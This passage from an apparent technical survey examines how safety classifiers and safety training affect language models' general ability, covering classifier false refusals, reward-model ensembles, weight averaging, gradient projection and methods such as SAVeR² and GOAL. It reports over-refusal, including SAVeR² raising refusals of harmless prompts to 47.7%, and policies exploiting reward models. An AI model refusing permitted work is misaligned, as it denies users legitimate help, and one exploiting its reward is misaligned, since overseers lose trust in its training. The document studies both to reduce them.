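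Anthropic can change such a classifier without retraining the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking subjects such as virology and toxicology. Over-refusal learned by the model itself would have been harder to correct, because further training could also have affected other behaviour.

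Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives an unusually clean measurement of how much the classifiers reduce performance. The two models have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users, so the safeguards should account for any difference beyond chance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to security safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to security. The gap is larger than most of the losses on general benchmarks after reinforcement learning for safety, even though none of it reflects lost ability.

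Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless uses and says it chose a wide safety margin because of the model's hacking ability. These classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still intervene more readily than those on Opus 5. The use of classifiers is spreading to cheaper models. In September 2026, Sonnet 5.5 became the first model in its line to launch with security classifiers and fallbacks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). In November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 continued the arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

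### What developers and outsiders can establish

A developer can test the same model with its classifiers on and off, and can count how often the classifiers intervene in real use. Outsiders normally can't do either. But the developer also chooses the test prompts and decides what counts as a harmless request. Anthropic's 0.23% can't be compared directly with the 11.1% for Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench, because OR-Bench consists entirely of prompts likely to cause mistaken refusals.

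Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparisons on its launch page for Opus 5.5. He cites 35 reports from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about unwarranted refusals in April 2026, more than in any earlier month. The reports show that users ran into the problem, but a refusal rate can't be calculated from them because the number of requests is unknown. The rise could reflect more users as well as more refusals.

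Outside auditors can give the same prompts to many models and publish every result. If the models have open weights, other researchers can repeat the test on exactly the same models, and no hidden classifier can affect the results. Al Hasan and Biswas tested only open-weight models, so their audit has no figures for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Auditing a deployed service is harder, as evaluators found with Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request through Anthropic's API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get.

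The way flagged tasks are counted can change a score considerably. Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of tasks, its fallback, Opus 4.8, solves 60%, and the classifiers flag 10% of tasks at random. Leaving out the flagged tasks gives a score of 80%, counting the fallback's answers gives 78%, and counting every flagged task as a failure gives 72%. An evaluator who took 72% as Fable 5's own ability would report an eight-point loss that retraining the model could not fix, because the classifiers caused it.

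Neither kind of evidence shows how much reinforcement learning contributes to over-refusal. To measure this, a developer would have to run XSTest or OR-Bench on the same model immediately before and after the reinforcement-learning stage, with the same system prompt and the classifiers off, and report harmful answers as well as refusals.

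## Tests of methods meant to preserve general ability

Researchers have proposed remedies for errors in the reward, forgetting and over-refusal. Of the five methods from 2026 described here, only SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning. The others train on example answers or preference pairs. Developers could combine several of these with reinforcement learning, but the published tests don't show whether they would still have the same benefits.

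### Several reward models, or a limit on each

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. It helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models give an ordinary response scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and give an exploit 4.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1. The exploit has the higher average (1.5 against 1.0) but the lower minimum (0.7 against 0.9). Training on the minimum, or on the average minus a large enough penalty for disagreement, therefore favours the ordinary response.

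In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested both rules using Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. With best-of-n sampling, the rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, they always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the rest without reducing performance.

Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues reported a more cautious finding in *Helping or Herding?*: ensembles reduced exploitation but did not end it, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Toxicity classifiers trained on the same Jigsaw comments would probably share errors too, so an ensemble of them might still miss veiled insults.

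Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. A policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single unaveraged model.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, also from 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues instead limited each part of a reward made of several parts. They trained GPT-2 on dialogue and looked for the score on each part above which true quality fell. Training then adjusted the weight of each part to keep its average score near that point. In the earlier example with toxic, useful and bland text, a limit of 0.90 on the average proxy reward would stop training close to the best policy.

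Finding the right limit requires some measurement of true quality, as does choosing when to stop an ordinary run. The method therefore resembles the KL penalty, which works like early stopping, but it can limit one part of the reward while the others continue to rise. The published test used a small model and automatic quality metrics.

Safe RLHF, a related method from Dai and colleagues, limits harm instead. It maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping a separate cost model's average score below a threshold. The policy can still exploit the cost model, which may have the faults that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found, such as penalising certain terms regardless of context.

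### Averaging weights before and after training

A simple remedy for forgetting is to average the original model's weights with those of the trained model:

θ = (1 − a)θ0 + aθ_safe

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues averaged the parameters of the model from before and after RLHF. Giving less weight to the RLHF-trained model restores more of the original model. They compared this method with many other remedies and found that it gave the best trade-off between reward and retained ability. They improved it further by using different weights for different layers.

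Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compared several remedies, including averaging. They trained two chat models to refuse 10,000 prompts from a safety data set, first by imitation and then by DPO. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. StrongReject measures resistance to disguised harmful requests, and the WildChat column gives the share of toxic prompts the model refused. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

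| Model | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| With a LoRA adapter | 100.0 | 69.9 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

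Averaging recovered 69% of the drop on IFEval but erased 44% of the gain on StrongReject. Mixing in general data, the supervised counterpart of PPO-ptx, erased as much of the safety gain and recovered less of the IFEval drop. The LoRA run lost the most ability, so training fewer parameters does not by itself protect a model. That run used a learning rate 100 times as high as the others, which may explain the larger loss.

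### Removing part of each update

The last row of the table shows Sun, Zhang and colleagues' own method, orthogonal gradient projection. It is meant to prevent forgetting by removing the part of each update that would damage general ability.

In a hypothetical model with two parameters, x and y, increasing x reduces general ability, while a small change in y has no effect on it. Safety training would increase x by 3 and y by 4. The method removes the change in x, so the update becomes (0, 4). For a very small step, general ability stays the same and the safety loss falls at 16/25, or 64%, of the original rate.

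In a real model, the damaging direction is a combination of many parameters. The program estimates it from gradients on small samples of general data, here 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two gradients, the safety gradient g becomes

g′ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

This protection can fail because the damaging direction changes as the model's parameters change. Suppose the loss on general tasks is x + 0.1y². At the start, when y = 0, only changes in x affect this loss. By the time y has reached 5, the general loss has risen by 2.5, and a small increase in y does as much harm as the same increase in x. A program that still used the original direction would apply (0, 4) and do more damage. Measuring the direction again would reduce the proposed update from (3, 4) to (−0.5, 0.5), which does no immediate harm but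 lowers the safety loss at only 2% of the rate of the full (3, 4) update.

The method also can't protect an ability that the general data doesn't cover. If the model's knowledge of chemistry depended on y, the method would not reduce the damage from the update (0, 4). And if safety could improve only through x, the method would leave no update for the model to learn from.

Two of these failures appeared when Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to DPO alone. When they measured the directions only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% without projection. Remeasuring them every five steps raised it to 3.35%. Using only the helpfulness data gave 1.94%, so the truthfulness data provided most of the protection on that test.

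The Qwen result on IFEval is encouraging because the projected model recovered nearly all of the loss and resisted attacks about as well as the model trained without projection, but its MMLU score was 1.5 points lower. Projection raised Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score from 43.3% to 57.7%, but its StrongReject score fell from 99.9% to 94.5% and its refusals of toxic WildChat prompts fell from 59.4% to 45.8%. Some of Llama's recovered ability may therefore come from weaker safety training.

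Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that average gain rose from 34.0% to 42.7% in the Qwen comparison. This figure averages each test's percentage change from the original model, so tests with low starting scores have a large influence. The rise on SimpleQA from 0.5% to 3.0% accounts for 7.5 points of the increase. SimpleQA also counts refusals as failures, and the safety data taught the models to refuse. The researchers used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't show how much of the loss was over-refusal rather than forgetting.

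### Safety data in the model's own words

Two remedies for reasoning models change the training examples. Neither uses reinforcement learning, but both share one of its advantages, which is that the model learns from text it would plausibly write.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* starts with an existing safety data set written by another model. The model being trained rewrites each piece of reasoning and each answer in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, a filter rejects it and the original text is kept. The model then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on the resulting data.

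The table shows results for s1.1-7B, in percent. The safety column averages the share of safe answers on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

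The untouched model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. R1-ACT gives the best comparison, because rewriting its training examples doubled the reasoning score at equal safety, though that score was still 15.5 points below the untouched model's. In another test with 600 DirectRefusal examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples rose from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the wording itself matters.

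The damage from the original wording may be unusually large here because training used the same number of passes and the same high learning rate as in *Safety Tax*. When the researchers trained a small adapter at a fifth of that rate, the rewritten DirectRefusal data gave 98.7% safety with no loss of reasoning accuracy, which was 59.2%. The original data had no effect on average safety under those settings, so that experiment can't show how much the rewriting reduced the damage.

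*ThinkSafe* trains a model on its own answers instead of answers from an outside source. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful and harmless prompts, with an instruction to refuse added only to the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 removes unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction.

The instruction to refuse can shift the answers away from what the model would normally write, but without it the model may produce too few safe answers to train on. One version without the instruction kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time would pass about 3% of the time. After training with that version, Qwen3-8B's combined rate of harmful answers and mistaken refusals was 21.3%, compared with 19.6% before training and 4.5% after training with the instruction.

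*ThinkSafe* also compares the method with GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The first column below shows the same combined error rate, so lower is better.

| Method | Safety errors (%) | Reasoning (%) | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2 | 45.0 | None |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.6 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |

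GRPO did not lower the reasoning score, so this experiment gives no sign of a safety tax from reinforcement learning. ThinkSafe was safer and needed less compute. Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and graded the three tests of harmful answers, so part of the safety gain may come from the classifier's errors. The comparison with GRPO is fairer, since GRPO's reward also came from the safety classifier. The experiment used only one very small model, which is a narrow basis for judging the two approaches.

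### SAVeR² and reinforcement learning with several rewards

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, keep reinforcement learning and change most of what surrounds it. Their method has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** The model imitates 100 examples in which a stronger model assesses a harmful request, refuses it and suggests a safe alternative.
2. **Choice of prompts.** The warmed-up model answers each candidate prompt several times. The prompt's difficulty d is one minus the average reward. The program discards the easiest tenth and samples the rest with weights proportional to exp(−(d − d*)²/2s²), where d* and s are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties.
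3. **GRPO.** The model trains on safety prompts together with problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects.

GRPO gets no training signal when all the responses in a group get the same score. The second stage addresses this by weighting prompts by difficulty. If d* is 0.5 and s is 0.2, a prompt with a difficulty of 0.9 has 14% of the weight of a prompt at 0.5. When Sun, Liu and colleagues trained on randomly chosen prompts, training did not converge.

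The safety reward is the sum of four scores, for recognising the risk in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful advice. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns them. Its grades agreed with human grades in 90% to 94% of cases, which leaves errors that a policy could exploit. Only the rewards for mathematics and code come from exact, programmatic checks.

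SAVeR² also uses gradient projection, but only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. In the two-parameter example, it would leave an update of (−3, 4) unchanged because decreasing x improves general ability, whereas Sun, Zhang and colleagues' version would cut it to (0, 4). SAVeR² measures the reasoning gradient at every step, so the direction stays current. To preserve more of the safety update, it uses only the reasoning problems that conflict least with that update. This weakens protection for the problems it leaves out, which are most at risk.

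A theorem in the paper limits the total increase in reasoning loss to (L/2) Σ η²‖v‖², where L bounds the curvature of the reasoning loss, η is the learning rate and v is the combined gradient at each step. This limit is above zero and grows with the number of steps, so it allows some forgetting, despite the paper's statement that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax.

The table gives results, in percent, for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The PPO and GRPO models were trained on a single safety score. The second column leaves out two of the eight safety measures, both of which depend on whether the model identifies the risk in its reasoning.

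| Method | Safety, all measures | Safety, without the two reasoning measures | General ability | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 49.3 | 65.5 | 39.8 |
| PPO | 83.5 | 94.5 | 62.1 | 31.3 |
| GRPO | 78.6 | 94.2 | 61.7 | 34.9 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 97.8 | 64.8 | 33.7 |

SAVeR² leads GRPO by 14 points in safety, but by under 4 points when the reasoning measures are excluded. Its large lead on those measures is unsurprising, because it was the only method in the table with a reward for that kind of reasoning. PPO and GRPO lost 3 to 4 points in general ability, while SAVeR² lost less than one. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, SAVeR² lost 6 points and did slightly worse than GRPO. The test has only 166 problems, so the loss is ten problems and the gap from GRPO is two.

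Removing the projection lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 93.1% to 90.6%, and the model solved two fewer problems on LiveCodeBench. These differences are too small to show that the projection caused the better scores. Much of the benefit might come from training on reasoning problems, since removing those problems also lowered MATH500 accuracy to 90.6%.

Over-refusal is a more serious problem. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless but alarming prompts. SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when training included harmless prompts with a reward for answering them. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without harmless prompts, so they appear to come from the model with the 47.7% refusal rate. The version trained with harmless prompts was less safe, averaging 96.1% on two of the safety tests instead of 99.0%.

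Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its combined score for safe answers and safe reasoning rose from 47.1 to 78.4, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. If they used all of MMLU, that drop is larger than chance would explain.

### GOAL and over-refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents GOAL, a method that uses projection to reduce over-refusal. GOAL fine-tunes a model without reinforcement learning, using 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 harmless prompts that sound risky.

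Chen, Hao and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful prompts point in a few shared directions, probably because refusals are alike. Risky-sounding prompts have helpful target answers, but their gradients partly overlap with these directions. GOAL finds the ten strongest refusal directions and removes them from the risky-sounding prompts' gradients. It doesn't change the harmful prompts' gradients, so the model still learns to refuse those prompts. A second loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and risky-sounding prompts.

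The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts answered on two over-refusal tests, together with safety on a group of four data sets and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | Safety | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 26.5 | 76.0 | 99.8 | 46.8 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 92.3 | 97.9 | 47.0 |
| | GOAL | 77.0 | 97.0 | 98.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 62.3 | 64.0 | 97.5 | 50.6 |
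| | Plain fine-tuning | 58.1 | 74.7 | 97.7 | 50.2 |
| | GOAL | 70.1 | 87.3 | 98.8 | 50.6 |

Models trained with GOAL answered more harmless prompts than models trained with plain fine-tuning, at similar or slightly better safety. The improvement on OKTest is especially useful evidence because none of the training prompts came from it. For Llama, though, plain fine-tuning on the same examples accounted for 40 of the 51 points gained on OR-Bench-Hard, so most of the benefit came from the data. Projection alone gave 72.0%, and the second loss alone gave 69.0%.

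The models are old and already refused unusually often, so there was more to correct than in most current models. GOAL also assumes that the developer has good answers to risky-sounding prompts. In reinforcement learning, a reward for helpful but safe answers, as in safe-completions, serves the same purpose as those answers, and nobody has yet tested whether adding projection would help further.

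### How fair the comparisons are

A method can look more effective than it is if the baseline model was trained for too long, or if the method preserved general ability by limiting how much the model's safety improved.

| Method | Reinforcement learning? | Length of training | Equal safety when comparing ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient projection | No | Fixed number of passes | Roughly for Qwen, not for Llama |
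| Distribution-grounded refinement | No | Five passes | On two of three data sets |
| ThinkSafe | No | Three passes | No, ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO |
| SAVeR² | Yes, GRPO | Until the reward converged | No, SAVeR² was safer |
| GOAL | No | Five passes | Roughly |

None of these stopping rules selects the baseline's best checkpoint. This matters most for distribution-grounded refinement. Training on just ten DirectRefusal examples in their original wording raised average safety from 38.3% to 89.3%. In a separate test, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with a small subset of the data to 16.4% as the researchers added more. A baseline that stopped early might therefore have kept much more ability with a moderate loss of safety. It would still have refused too often, since the model trained on ten examples refused about half of XSTest's harmless prompts.

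Few of the studies report how much their results would vary between training runs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they report no error bars, and the tables in *SAVeR²* have none. *ThinkSafe* averages eight answers per reasoning problem, which reduces noise from sampling but not from training. Chen, Hao and colleagues include a significance analysis and a human evaluation.

None of the five papers tests any of the other four papers' methods. Lin and colleagues' weight averaging has some outside support, since it also recovered ability in experiments by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, but there it greatly reduced safety.

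Results for the same training data can vary between research groups. Three papers report AIME24 scores for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning on the STAR-1 data set. Jia and colleagues found a change from 46.3% to 46.9%, *ThinkSafe* from 49.6% to 45.8%, and Sun, Liu and colleagues from 56.7% to 53.3%. The original model's score varied by about 10 points, and the estimated effect of the training ranged from a small gain to a loss of nearly 4 points. SAVeR²'s 3-point lead over GRPO in general ability, measured on the same model, is smaller than both of these ranges.
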